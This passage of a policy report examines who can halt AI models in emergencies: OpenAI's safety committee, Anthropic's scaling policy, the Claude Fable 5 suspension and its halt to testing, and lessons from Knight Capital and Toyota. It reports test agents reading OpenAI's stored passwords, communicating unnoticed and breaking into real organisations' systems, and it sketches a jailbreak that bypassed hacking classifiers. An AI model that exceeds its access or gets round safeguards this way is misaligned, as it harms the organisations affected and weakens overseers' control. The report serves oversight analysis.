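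Both accounts can be right, because they describe different kinds of decision. Before a release, the committee's slowness favours safety, because the model stays in the laboratory until the members are satisfied, and a director's request for more results delays the release. Once a system is running, in training or in customers' hands, slowness works against safety. The system keeps running while the members wait for information, and management does not need to persuade them of anything.

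The committee can have very little time to act. Agents read OpenAI's stored passwords and keys two hours and 40 minutes after the alert of 19 July 2026. If managers had taken one hour to decide that the committee should know, two hours to get enough members on a call, and one hour to brief them and get a decision, the order would have come four hours after the alert, an hour and 20 minutes too late. These intervals are hypothetical, but they are generous, as the staff on duty took more than four hours to begin stopping the tests.

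The committee's access to information is a harder problem than its meeting schedule. Its chair receives what the company's directors receive, and the directors know what management has told them. In May and June, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating. Kolter could not have learned this by attending board meetings, because no one there knew it.

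The committee weakens one objection to senior authority but does little about the others. Its members have less reason than executives to protect a launch date. Of the four members from 2024, only D'Angelo, whose company is a major OpenAI customer, appears on Not For Private Gain's list of directors with commercial ties. But the committee's members are harder to reach than the chief executive and less familiar with the details.

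The committee can still help in an emergency if it acts beforehand. It approves the safety framework and can require mitigation measures, including pre-authorised stops. It could require OpenAI to write down when on-call staff must halt a test or withdraw a model, and to inform the committee within a fixed number of hours after they do. It could also insist on approving every restart. There was time for a meeting before the restarts of 7 July, 28 August and 1 October, and the first led to the breach within days.

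The nonprofit can also fix the lack of staff. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A few full-time investigators with access to incident records would make the members much less dependent on management's briefings. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who later co-wrote the critics' report, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" if the committee could hire staff. He thought the commitments might otherwise "just be the words on paper".

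Outside assessors may become another source of information. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic, which had promised evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfils its commitments under a White House accord.

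## Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and its halt to testing in 2026

Anthropic leaves most decisions about stopping its Claude models to two executives, and its directors usually hear about these decisions afterwards. In June 2026 it cut off every user of its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch, because the US government had ordered it to shut out foreigners. In July and August it chose to halt some tests and training while it investigated what its models had done in earlier tests.

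### Who may decide what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. It deals mainly with models that could sabotage the work of people who rely on them, automate research, or help people make chemical or biological weapons. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, how it limits the danger, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Most of the decisions in the table are about these reports. The July changes did not affect anyone's powers, so the same people held them in June.

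| Who | What they may decide | What they hear |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling officer, the employee who puts the policy into practice | Approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model; interprets the policy | Reports from staff that the company is breaking the policy |
| Chief executive | With the officer, makes the final judgment on each Risk Report and on the plans that depend on it | The draft report and staff comments on it |
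| Board | Approves changes to the policy, and some Risk Reports | Most Risk Reports after approval; a quarterly update on staff complaints |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose some of its directors | Approves the same Risk Reports as the board; can demand an outside review and approves the reviewers | Most Risk Reports after approval; regular briefings |

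The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on what its competitors are doing. For example, if the company concludes that AI is creating a high risk across the industry, but that holding Claude back would change little because rivals sell similar models, the chief executive and the officer cannot go ahead without that approval. In other cases, they decide first and promptly inform the board and the Trust.

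The policy has no procedure for withdrawing a model that customers already use. The two executives decide on deployment, so they could presumably order a withdrawal, but the policy sets no trigger or deadline for one and creates no on-call post to handle it. The policy's list of dangerous abilities also omits hacking, which was the issue in both 2026 stops. Anthropic deals with hacking through the safeguards it builds into each model.

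Employees who think the company is breaking the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person from retaliation. Its quarterly updates to the board must include complaints it could not substantiate, and it must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. Since February 2026, employees can also ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

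This would make it harder for executives to dismiss a complaint, as some at OpenAI did when two employees emailed them about weak monitoring. But the procedure covers only breaches of the policy. If an engineer notices a test agent reaching the internet, that is odd and perhaps dangerous, but it may not break the policy.

### The earlier pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made a firmer public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

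Version 3, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, replaced this with narrower promises to delay. They cover only models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a comparable cost, or that have begun to speed up AI progress dramatically. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

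If a rival is two months behind and careless about safety, neither promise applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic may then go ahead. This may well be the usual situation in a close race between several companies.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that detailed lists of required safeguards written years ahead proved too rigid. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so even where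 neither promise applies.

The new policy drew criticism, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. One objection is that every developer can use Anthropic's argument, and if each refuses to pause because the others might not, nobody pauses. A public promise from one company was a possible way out of this. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is in the lead, using incomplete information about its rivals and with a commercial interest in the answer. Some critics doubt that the Trust would restrain the company in practice. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the new reports let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

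Anthropic's argument has some force, because a company under enough pressure might have broken the old promise anyway, and the new reports require it to explain itself. The new policy's weakness is inside the company, where employees have less leverage to hold back a model. In 2025 they could point to a rule, but since February they have usually had to persuade executives to use their discretion, and they cannot report executives who decline.

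### The order to shut out foreigners

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that seem to seek or give help with hacking.

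By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a jailbreak, a way to get round these safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Politico reported a different version, in which the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

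Accounts of the next day conflict. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had not warned the company of any threat to national security before giving it 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or remove the model. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026)). Officials may have begun with informal requests on Thursday and set the deadline on Friday, which would explain both figures. But Nolan reports that the government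 first contacted Anthropic on Friday, and each side had reason to make the other look unreasonable.

The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive used export controls to bar every foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

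The government therefore forced the stop, but it did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Barring selected users is one of the milder corrections that O'Brien and colleagues list, but a developer can use it only if it knows who its users are. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls of this kind. Collecting every user's nationality would have drawbacks, most obviously for privacy.

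Access ended that Friday, so the shutdown took less than seven hours. OpenAI had needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025, but it was replacing the model with another for hundreds of millions of users, while Anthropic only had to switch two models off. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and its announcement did not recommend a particular replacement. Most customers who had adopted Fable that week still had their prompts for an older Claude model, so going back was probably easy. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for software flaws had no equally capable Claude model to return to.

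### Whether Anthropic should have stopped sooner

Amodei could have withdrawn Fable himself on Friday afternoon. According to Politico, he told officials that the bypass was narrow and was not a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. He was easy to reach and seems to have understood the technical point, so the first two objections to senior authority, delay and lack of detail, do not explain his refusal. The third objection, commercial interest, might explain it. Anthropic had launched its most powerful public model three days earlier and had filed paperwork to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

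He may still have been right. By Anthropic's account, the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones of its own and two from OpenAI, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable protected nobody. Anthropic says the government's own AI testing centre, CAISI, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

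These results come from Anthropic, which had an interest in finding them. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and Anthropic says officials described the evidence only verbally. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Financial Express said the grounds for this suspicion were unclear. Anthropic disputed the claim and said officials had never raised it with the company.

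The warning also lost detail on its way to the cabinet. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models, but a day later the government acted against only one developer. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the government was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on others. Senior people passed the warning from a research team to the cabinet faster than any ordinary channel would have, then acted without agreeing with Anthropic on how severe the jailbreak was.

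Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the model within 90 minutes. Training a better classifier took more than two weeks, so removal was the only option Anthropic could complete in time. A temporary limit might have been quicker, such as sending every request that involved finding flaws in code to an older model until the repair was ready. Both sides would have needed to agree beforehand that such a measure was enough.

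### How Fable 5 came back

The government lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June, it allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

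A classifier that Anthropic trained and a set of promises it made seem to have persuaded officials to lift the controls. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised to detect and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for future models. TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

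The directive had not listed conditions for a restart, so Anthropic had to negotiate them while the models were off. Anthropic had argued from the start that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. However, the suspension led to a stronger safeguard in 18 days, which Anthropic might not have built so quickly without the ban. If the flaws were as minor as Anthropic says, the safeguard may have mattered less than the promises.

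To avoid a repeat, Anthropic is drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, since asking a model to fix code is simple. With such a scale, officials and the company could still have disagreed about the total score, but they would have used the same criteria.

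Anthropic also promised a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, it will begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. This is close to a pre-authorised stop, but the company's example of a severe case is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, by which point the harm is under way. A useful trigger would have to cover techniques capable of such damage before anyone tries to use them that way.

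### The search through old tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own models' evaluations for similar incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Anthropic had therefore held evidence of the problem for about three months before recognising it. Between 91 and 120 days passed from the intrusion to the disclosure on 30 July, depending on the day in April when it occurred. A team at OpenAI had at least seen the agents misbehaving, whereas Anthropic found the evidence in its transcripts only when it searched them after a competitor had published its own failure. A warning system that depends on rivals having accidents and admitting to them is a poor one. Monthly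 searches of the same kind would have found the April intrusion long before July, assuming that it was as easy to recognise then.

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations, which measure how well models can hack, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement and a week before its own. According to its 31 August post, it also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks, some of which give the model tools that could do damage outside the simulation. The post did not describe a halt to all training, so this pause was narrower than OpenAI's in September.

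Neither step took anything away from customers, so the decision was much easier than withdrawing Fable, which had taken a product off the market and annoyed users worldwide. But halting tests creates a safety risk that halting sales does not. Developers use cyber evaluations to learn whether a model has become dangerous, so the longer the evaluations stop, the less a developer knows about the models it is still training or already selling. A pause like this needs an end date or a safer way to run the tests.

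### The engineers Anthropic moved

Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security and alignment work. Someone with authority over all their managers had to decide that this work mattered more than their existing projects. An on-call engineer with the authority to stop a faulty test could have done so within minutes, as OpenAI now expects its own staff to do, but she could not have reassigned engineers who work for other managers with their own deadlines.

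If the 150 engineers worked on this for six weeks, they spent about 17 person-years on it. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each engineer, that cost Anthropic about $8.7 million, and delaying their other work probably cost more. This is a small sum for a company valued at $965 billion, but far more than anyone on a night shift could commit.

Anthropic needed the 150 engineers for the repair, but it did not depend on their availability to halt the evaluations on 23 July.

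The authority to reassign staff can also help prevent incidents. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by transferring staff from various teams. They worked on stopping customers from misusing the model. The April intrusion, in which a model misbehaved while Anthropic was testing it, had already happened. If executives had sent a few of those people to check that the test environments were properly sealed, Anthropic might have avoided the later break-ins and needed far fewer engineers in July. But executives had no particular reason to do so before they knew about the April intrusion, so prevention also depended on detection.

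Much of this account relies on Anthropic's own statements, including the number of transcripts, the dates of the halts, the length of the training pause and the number of engineers. The organisations whose systems the models entered could confirm those break-ins, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic's search missed others. The fourth incident in September suggests that the first count was incomplete. The outside evaluators that Anthropic promised in September could check the company's figures, but they would struggle to establish who ordered the halt unless someone recorded it at the time.

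## Knight Capital's 45 minutes without a stop rule, 2012

Most of what outsiders know about the stops at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed staff. The failure at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, is better documented because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the country's stock markets, investigated it. On 1 August 2012, Knight's automated trading system traded billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (October 2013) sets out the SEC's findings in detail, down to individual servers and emails. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

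Knight's system was ordinary software, not AI, but like an AI service, it acted much faster than people could check, and its owner could switch it off centrally.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An order for 10,000 shares might become 50 orders for 200 shares each. Knight's software had to keep count of the shares it had bought so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete.

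SMARS still contained an old program, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step out of Power Peg to an earlier point in the system without retesting the program. After that, Power Peg would have sent orders indefinitely if anything had started it, but nothing did for seven years.

In 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. They also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on and would now switch on the new code. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to do so.

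Releasing software in stages usually lets a company catch a fault while it is small, but Knight got no warning because orders for the new scheme did not arrive until the scheme began. Seven servers then handled those orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent out orders repeatedly.

### The emails before the market opened

Knight could have found the fault before it lost any money. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began automatically emailing a group of Knight staff about orders for pre-market trading. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The group received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30.

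The first signal was a series of error emails that began 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them. Someone who knew the system might have realised from them that a server still held a program Knight believed it had deleted. The emails named the faulty program, so they would have been just as useful after the market opened at 9:30, but nobody used them to look for the cause. Copying them to executives would probably not have helped, since executives are even less likely than technicians to read routine error messages.

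### From 9:30 to 10:15

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other investors gained or lost money by trading at the distorted prices.

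Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's internal accounts when the market opened. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, a New York Times report by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, says that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes and that some employees sent alarmed messages to their managers. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), cited anonymous sources who put the exchange's first call at about 9:35 and said officials called several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

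Knight's managers therefore had the warning early, but could not tell where the orders were coming from because the account that was filling up held positions from several sources. The screen staff used to monitor positions did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. According to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

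Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the system while it was still trading.

Knight's delay seems to have come from managers not knowing which system was at fault. They knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, but they kept looking for the cause when they could have disconnected the firm without finding it. Commercial interest might explain the delay at xAI, but it can't explain Knight's, because Knight was losing its own money every minute. Slowness in reaching senior people doesn't explain it either, since managers knew so early.

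It is still unclear who stopped the trading. The Journal's account suggests that the exchange did. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a blog post based partly on second-hand accounts from insiders, reports that at 10:15 someone used a kill switch, a control that halts all trading at once, but does not name that person.

### The repair that spread the fault

During the 45 minutes, Knight's staff tried a rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which returned those servers to their July state.

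Those seven servers had been working correctly. Orders for the new scheme were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. If the orders were spread evenly, one in eight triggered the faulty program before the rollback, and all of them did afterwards.

The SEC did not publish the time of the rollback. The New York Times found that trading on the exchange was 12% above normal in the first minute and 116% above normal by the third. Trading peaked at six times the usual volume at 9:58, then fell sharply. The rollback might explain the peak, but so might a rise in incoming orders.

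The staff's mistake was understandable. Engineers often respond to a fault by reversing the latest change, which here was the new code, and the staff were right that the release had caused the trouble. But the July version had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag then. Knight had changed both the software and the orders reaching it, and the rollback reversed only the software. To undo the whole change, Knight would also have had to stop accepting orders for the new scheme.

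An AI developer could make the same mistake by restoring last month's model but keeping the instructions, tools or memory feature it built for the new one. Nobody would have tested that combination. Old material can also come back by accident, as Grok's abandoned instructions did in July 2025.

Switching everything off would have been safer for Knight because it would have worked whatever the cause. Staff only needed to know that the bad orders came from Knight, which the exchange was telling them. But it would have meant disconnecting the whole firm. If Knight had been sure that SMARS was to blame, it could have switched off that system alone, which handled about 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares.

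Customers could have coped with that for at least a day. TD Ameritrade, a large brokerage, described Knight as one of many firms to which it sent orders. Knight lost the business anyway, because TD Ameritrade and another broker, Scottrade, did not resume sending it orders until that Friday, two days after the failure.

Reverting makes more sense when staff know which change caused the fault and have checked what else depends on it. It may also be the better risk to take when being without the system is dangerous, as when a hospital relies on it and has no fallback. In that case, staff can revert one server first and watch what it does before touching the others. At Knight, that would have exposed the mistake on one server instead of seven, provided that someone could see what each server was sending. Knight lacked adequate controls for monitoring what left SMARS, so this precaution might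 have failed too.

### What each minute cost

If Knight lost the $460 million at a constant rate over the 45 minutes, it lost about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $409 million, and stopping after ten minutes about $358 million.

The constant rate is a simplification that probably understates the value of an early stop. Trading was lighter in the first few minutes than later, and large positions are harder to get rid of. Knight pushed prices against itself as it traded, and Goldman Sachs then agreed to buy the shares at a discount. If the position grew steadily and the loss per share grew in proportion to the position, the total loss would grow with the square of the time, so doubling the delay would quadruple the loss. The table compares the two assumptions.

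| Stop after | Loss at a constant rate | Amount saved | Loss if it grows with the square of time | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million | $454 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million | $23 million | $437 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million | $91 million | $369 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | None | $460 million | None |

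The true figures may well lie between the two. Either way, stopping at 9:40, five minutes after the exchange reportedly made its first call, would have saved Knight more than three-quarters of its losses.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than a person could. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. The account holding them had a limit of $2 million, which it would have passed in under a second at that rate, and in about eight seconds at a tenth of it. But the limit wasn't enforced automatically. Staff were supposed to know it, and SMARS kept sending orders after the account had passed it. Knight already had a pre-authorised stop elsewhere in the firm, where one trading group's strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

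### What the chief executive had certified

Knight was already legally required to have such limits. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and its main requirements applied from July 2011, with some delayed until that November. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must check orders before they reach the market. It must reject any that would take it or a customer past a pre-set limit on capital or credit, and any that look like mistakes, including duplicates. In effect, the rule requires a pre-authorised stop, because the firm chooses the limit in advance and its software enforces it.

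The SEC had foreseen a failure much like Knight's. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule also requires the chief executive or an equivalent officer to certify each year that the firm's controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. Some commenters on the draft wanted the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC refused because it thought it critical for a broker to give this responsibility to its "most senior management". It also expected the certification to make business and compliance staff talk to each other more.

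Knight's chief executive signed the certification in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule but did not state that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had earlier signed similar statements to him, and they also believed they were certifying compliance.

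The reviews behind the signatures were a more serious weakness than the wording, and better wording would hardly have changed what happened in August. Knight's compliance department had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. That could not show which controls were missing, and nobody had considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. When the chief executive signed, the written description of the controls still lacked important systems, and he knew that revisions were pending.

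Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, a question that an executive about to certify all the firm's controls could have raised.

The certification made the chief executive answer once a year for whether the controls existed, but the rule doesn't specify who must stop a faulty system, when, or how quickly. The SEC relied on the rule's general requirement to manage the risks of trading when it faulted Knight for lacking incident procedures. A chief executive who took the certification seriously might have asked for such procedures, but he could also have signed in good faith without them.

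The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. That was about 2.6% of Knight's loss, or what the firm lost every 70 seconds on average. The order penalized only the firm, not its chief executive. Knight's shareholders suffered far more, because a $400 million rescue gave most of the company to a group of investors.

One failure is weak evidence against requiring chief executives to certify their firms' risk controls. Other firms may have found and added missing limits because their chief executives were reluctant to sign without them, and the public would rarely learn of such fixes.

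### Kill switches and later rules

IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* reports that Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, hired IBM after the failure to examine how the firm developed its software, and that he planned to appoint a chief risk officer. The settlement also required Knight to pay for an independent consultant to review its incident response plans and the automatic link between its capital limits and its orders.

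Regulators and exchanges focused on kill switches. Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on Kill Switches to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* described the switch as a key takeaway from the SEC's *Roundtable on Technology and Trading* on 2 October 2012. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had suggested a wider set of measures the month before. According to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology*, these included limits on how many orders a firm can send in a given time, on its positions during the day, and on its profits and losses.

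In February 2014, Nasdaq, another large exchange, announced a kill switch that would cut off a member firm when it breached pre-set limits, according to Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014). The limits matter more than the switch. If the Journal's account is right, the New York Stock Exchange could already cut Knight off in August 2012, but spent about half an hour or more on phone calls first. A limit agreed in advance removes the need for those calls. When the exchange enforces it, the firm's staff also don't have to decide whether to stop trading while they are struggling with the fault.

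The Market Access Rule was still in force in 2025. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports an SEC estimate that 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year complying with it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has since issued guidance on supervising trading algorithms and required the people who design or significantly change them to register. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of a firm's controls as the basis for the chief executive's certification. A test that sent SMARS a burst of duplicate orders would probably have revealed the missing limit, which Knight's list of controls did not reveal.

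## Stopping without a senior's approval: Toyota and software teams

If Knight Capital had had a written rule on when to disconnect, a technician could have stopped the trading without consulting anyone. Part of the case for letting front-line staff do this is that warnings are delayed and lose detail on their way up, and that senior managers can agree in advance to accept the cost of a stop. If staff have to ask first, some warnings are also never passed up, because few engineers want to wake a vice-president over an alarm that is probably false.

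### Toyota's andon cord

Each workstation on a Toyota assembly line has a rope or button that any worker can use to report a problem, such as a part that doesn't fit. Toyota calls the system andon, after a Japanese word for a lamp. Any worker who sees a threat to a vehicle's quality may stop the line, according to Toyota UK's *Andon*, but in practice the line often keeps moving.

Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) describes what happens when a worker pulls the rope. A lamp lights on a signboard and a supervisor hurries to the station. The line keeps moving to a fixed position, where the workers have finished one complete job, and halts there only if the problem remains. This gives the supervisor time to help and avoids stopping people halfway through their tasks.

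Suppose each job takes 60 seconds and a worker pulls the rope 20 seconds into hers. The team leader has 40 seconds to reach her and help. Her section stops only if they don't fix the part in time. Stocks of part-built cars between the sections let the rest of the plant continue, as Lean Blog (2024) explains.

Toyota therefore involves somebody slightly more senior, but he is seconds away and the stop doesn't need his approval. If he comes late or can't solve the problem, the line stops. In most of the AI cases, the system kept running when nobody answered a warning.

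Toyota achieves this speed by keeping team leaders free. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes their job as being available when the line needs them, not producing parts every second. Between calls, they investigate the causes of earlier ones.

Workers also need to know that pulling the cord won't get them into trouble. IT Revolution, a publisher of books on software management, describes team leaders thanking whoever pulled it, whatever the reason. The habit of using the cord seems to matter more than the cord itself. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford pulled theirs about twice. The two factories may have differed in other ways, but Ford's is unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems. Graban (2024) argues in *Psychological Safety*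 that other companies can easily copy the cord but not the behaviour that makes it work.

Letting staff stop work without a senior's approval would be harder for an AI developer than it is for Toyota. A Toyota worker can usually see that a part doesn't fit, and a halt delays the plant by a few minutes. An engineer watching a model often can't tell whether odd output is a fault, and stopping the model may cut off customers worldwide.

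### Reverting first and explaining afterwards

Companies that run online services usually keep an engineer on call to respond to alarms at any hour. For serious faults, many use incident command, a system that fire services in California developed in the 1970s to coordinate crews from different departments. One person becomes the incident commander and directs the response, while others make the technical changes or keep managers and customers informed. The commander's authority comes from the role and lasts as long as the incident. A vice-president who joins the call is supposed to ask the commander for information rather than give the engineers orders.

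The on-call engineer acts on many faults before anyone has set up a call. Suppose a company releases a new version of its payment service at 2:00 a.m., and ten minutes later an alarm shows that one payment in ten is failing. The engineer sees that the release was the only recent change and restores the old version by 2:15, without yet knowing what was wrong with the new code. Over the next few days, her team writes a review, often called a postmortem, of how the fault got through. By convention the review looks for weaknesses in the system and doesn't blame individuals, so she has no reason to delay the rollback to prepare a defence of it.

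A rollback works only if the old version is still safe, and Knight's mistake was to return to one that wasn't. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute*, a Romanian report on automated repairs, describes how a rollback can also go wrong when the update has changed a database. If the new version stored customers' records in a new format, the old version may not be able to use them. Teams can avoid this by releasing small changes, keeping stored data compatible with the previous version, and practising rollbacks.

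### Surveys on approval by managers and boards

DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, has studied whether approval from outside a team makes software more reliable. It surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2023 asked them how strongly they agreed with statements about their team, such as that it could release its product on demand. DORA's four main measures are how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure, and how long the team takes to restore service. The researchers then test which practices are associated with better results.

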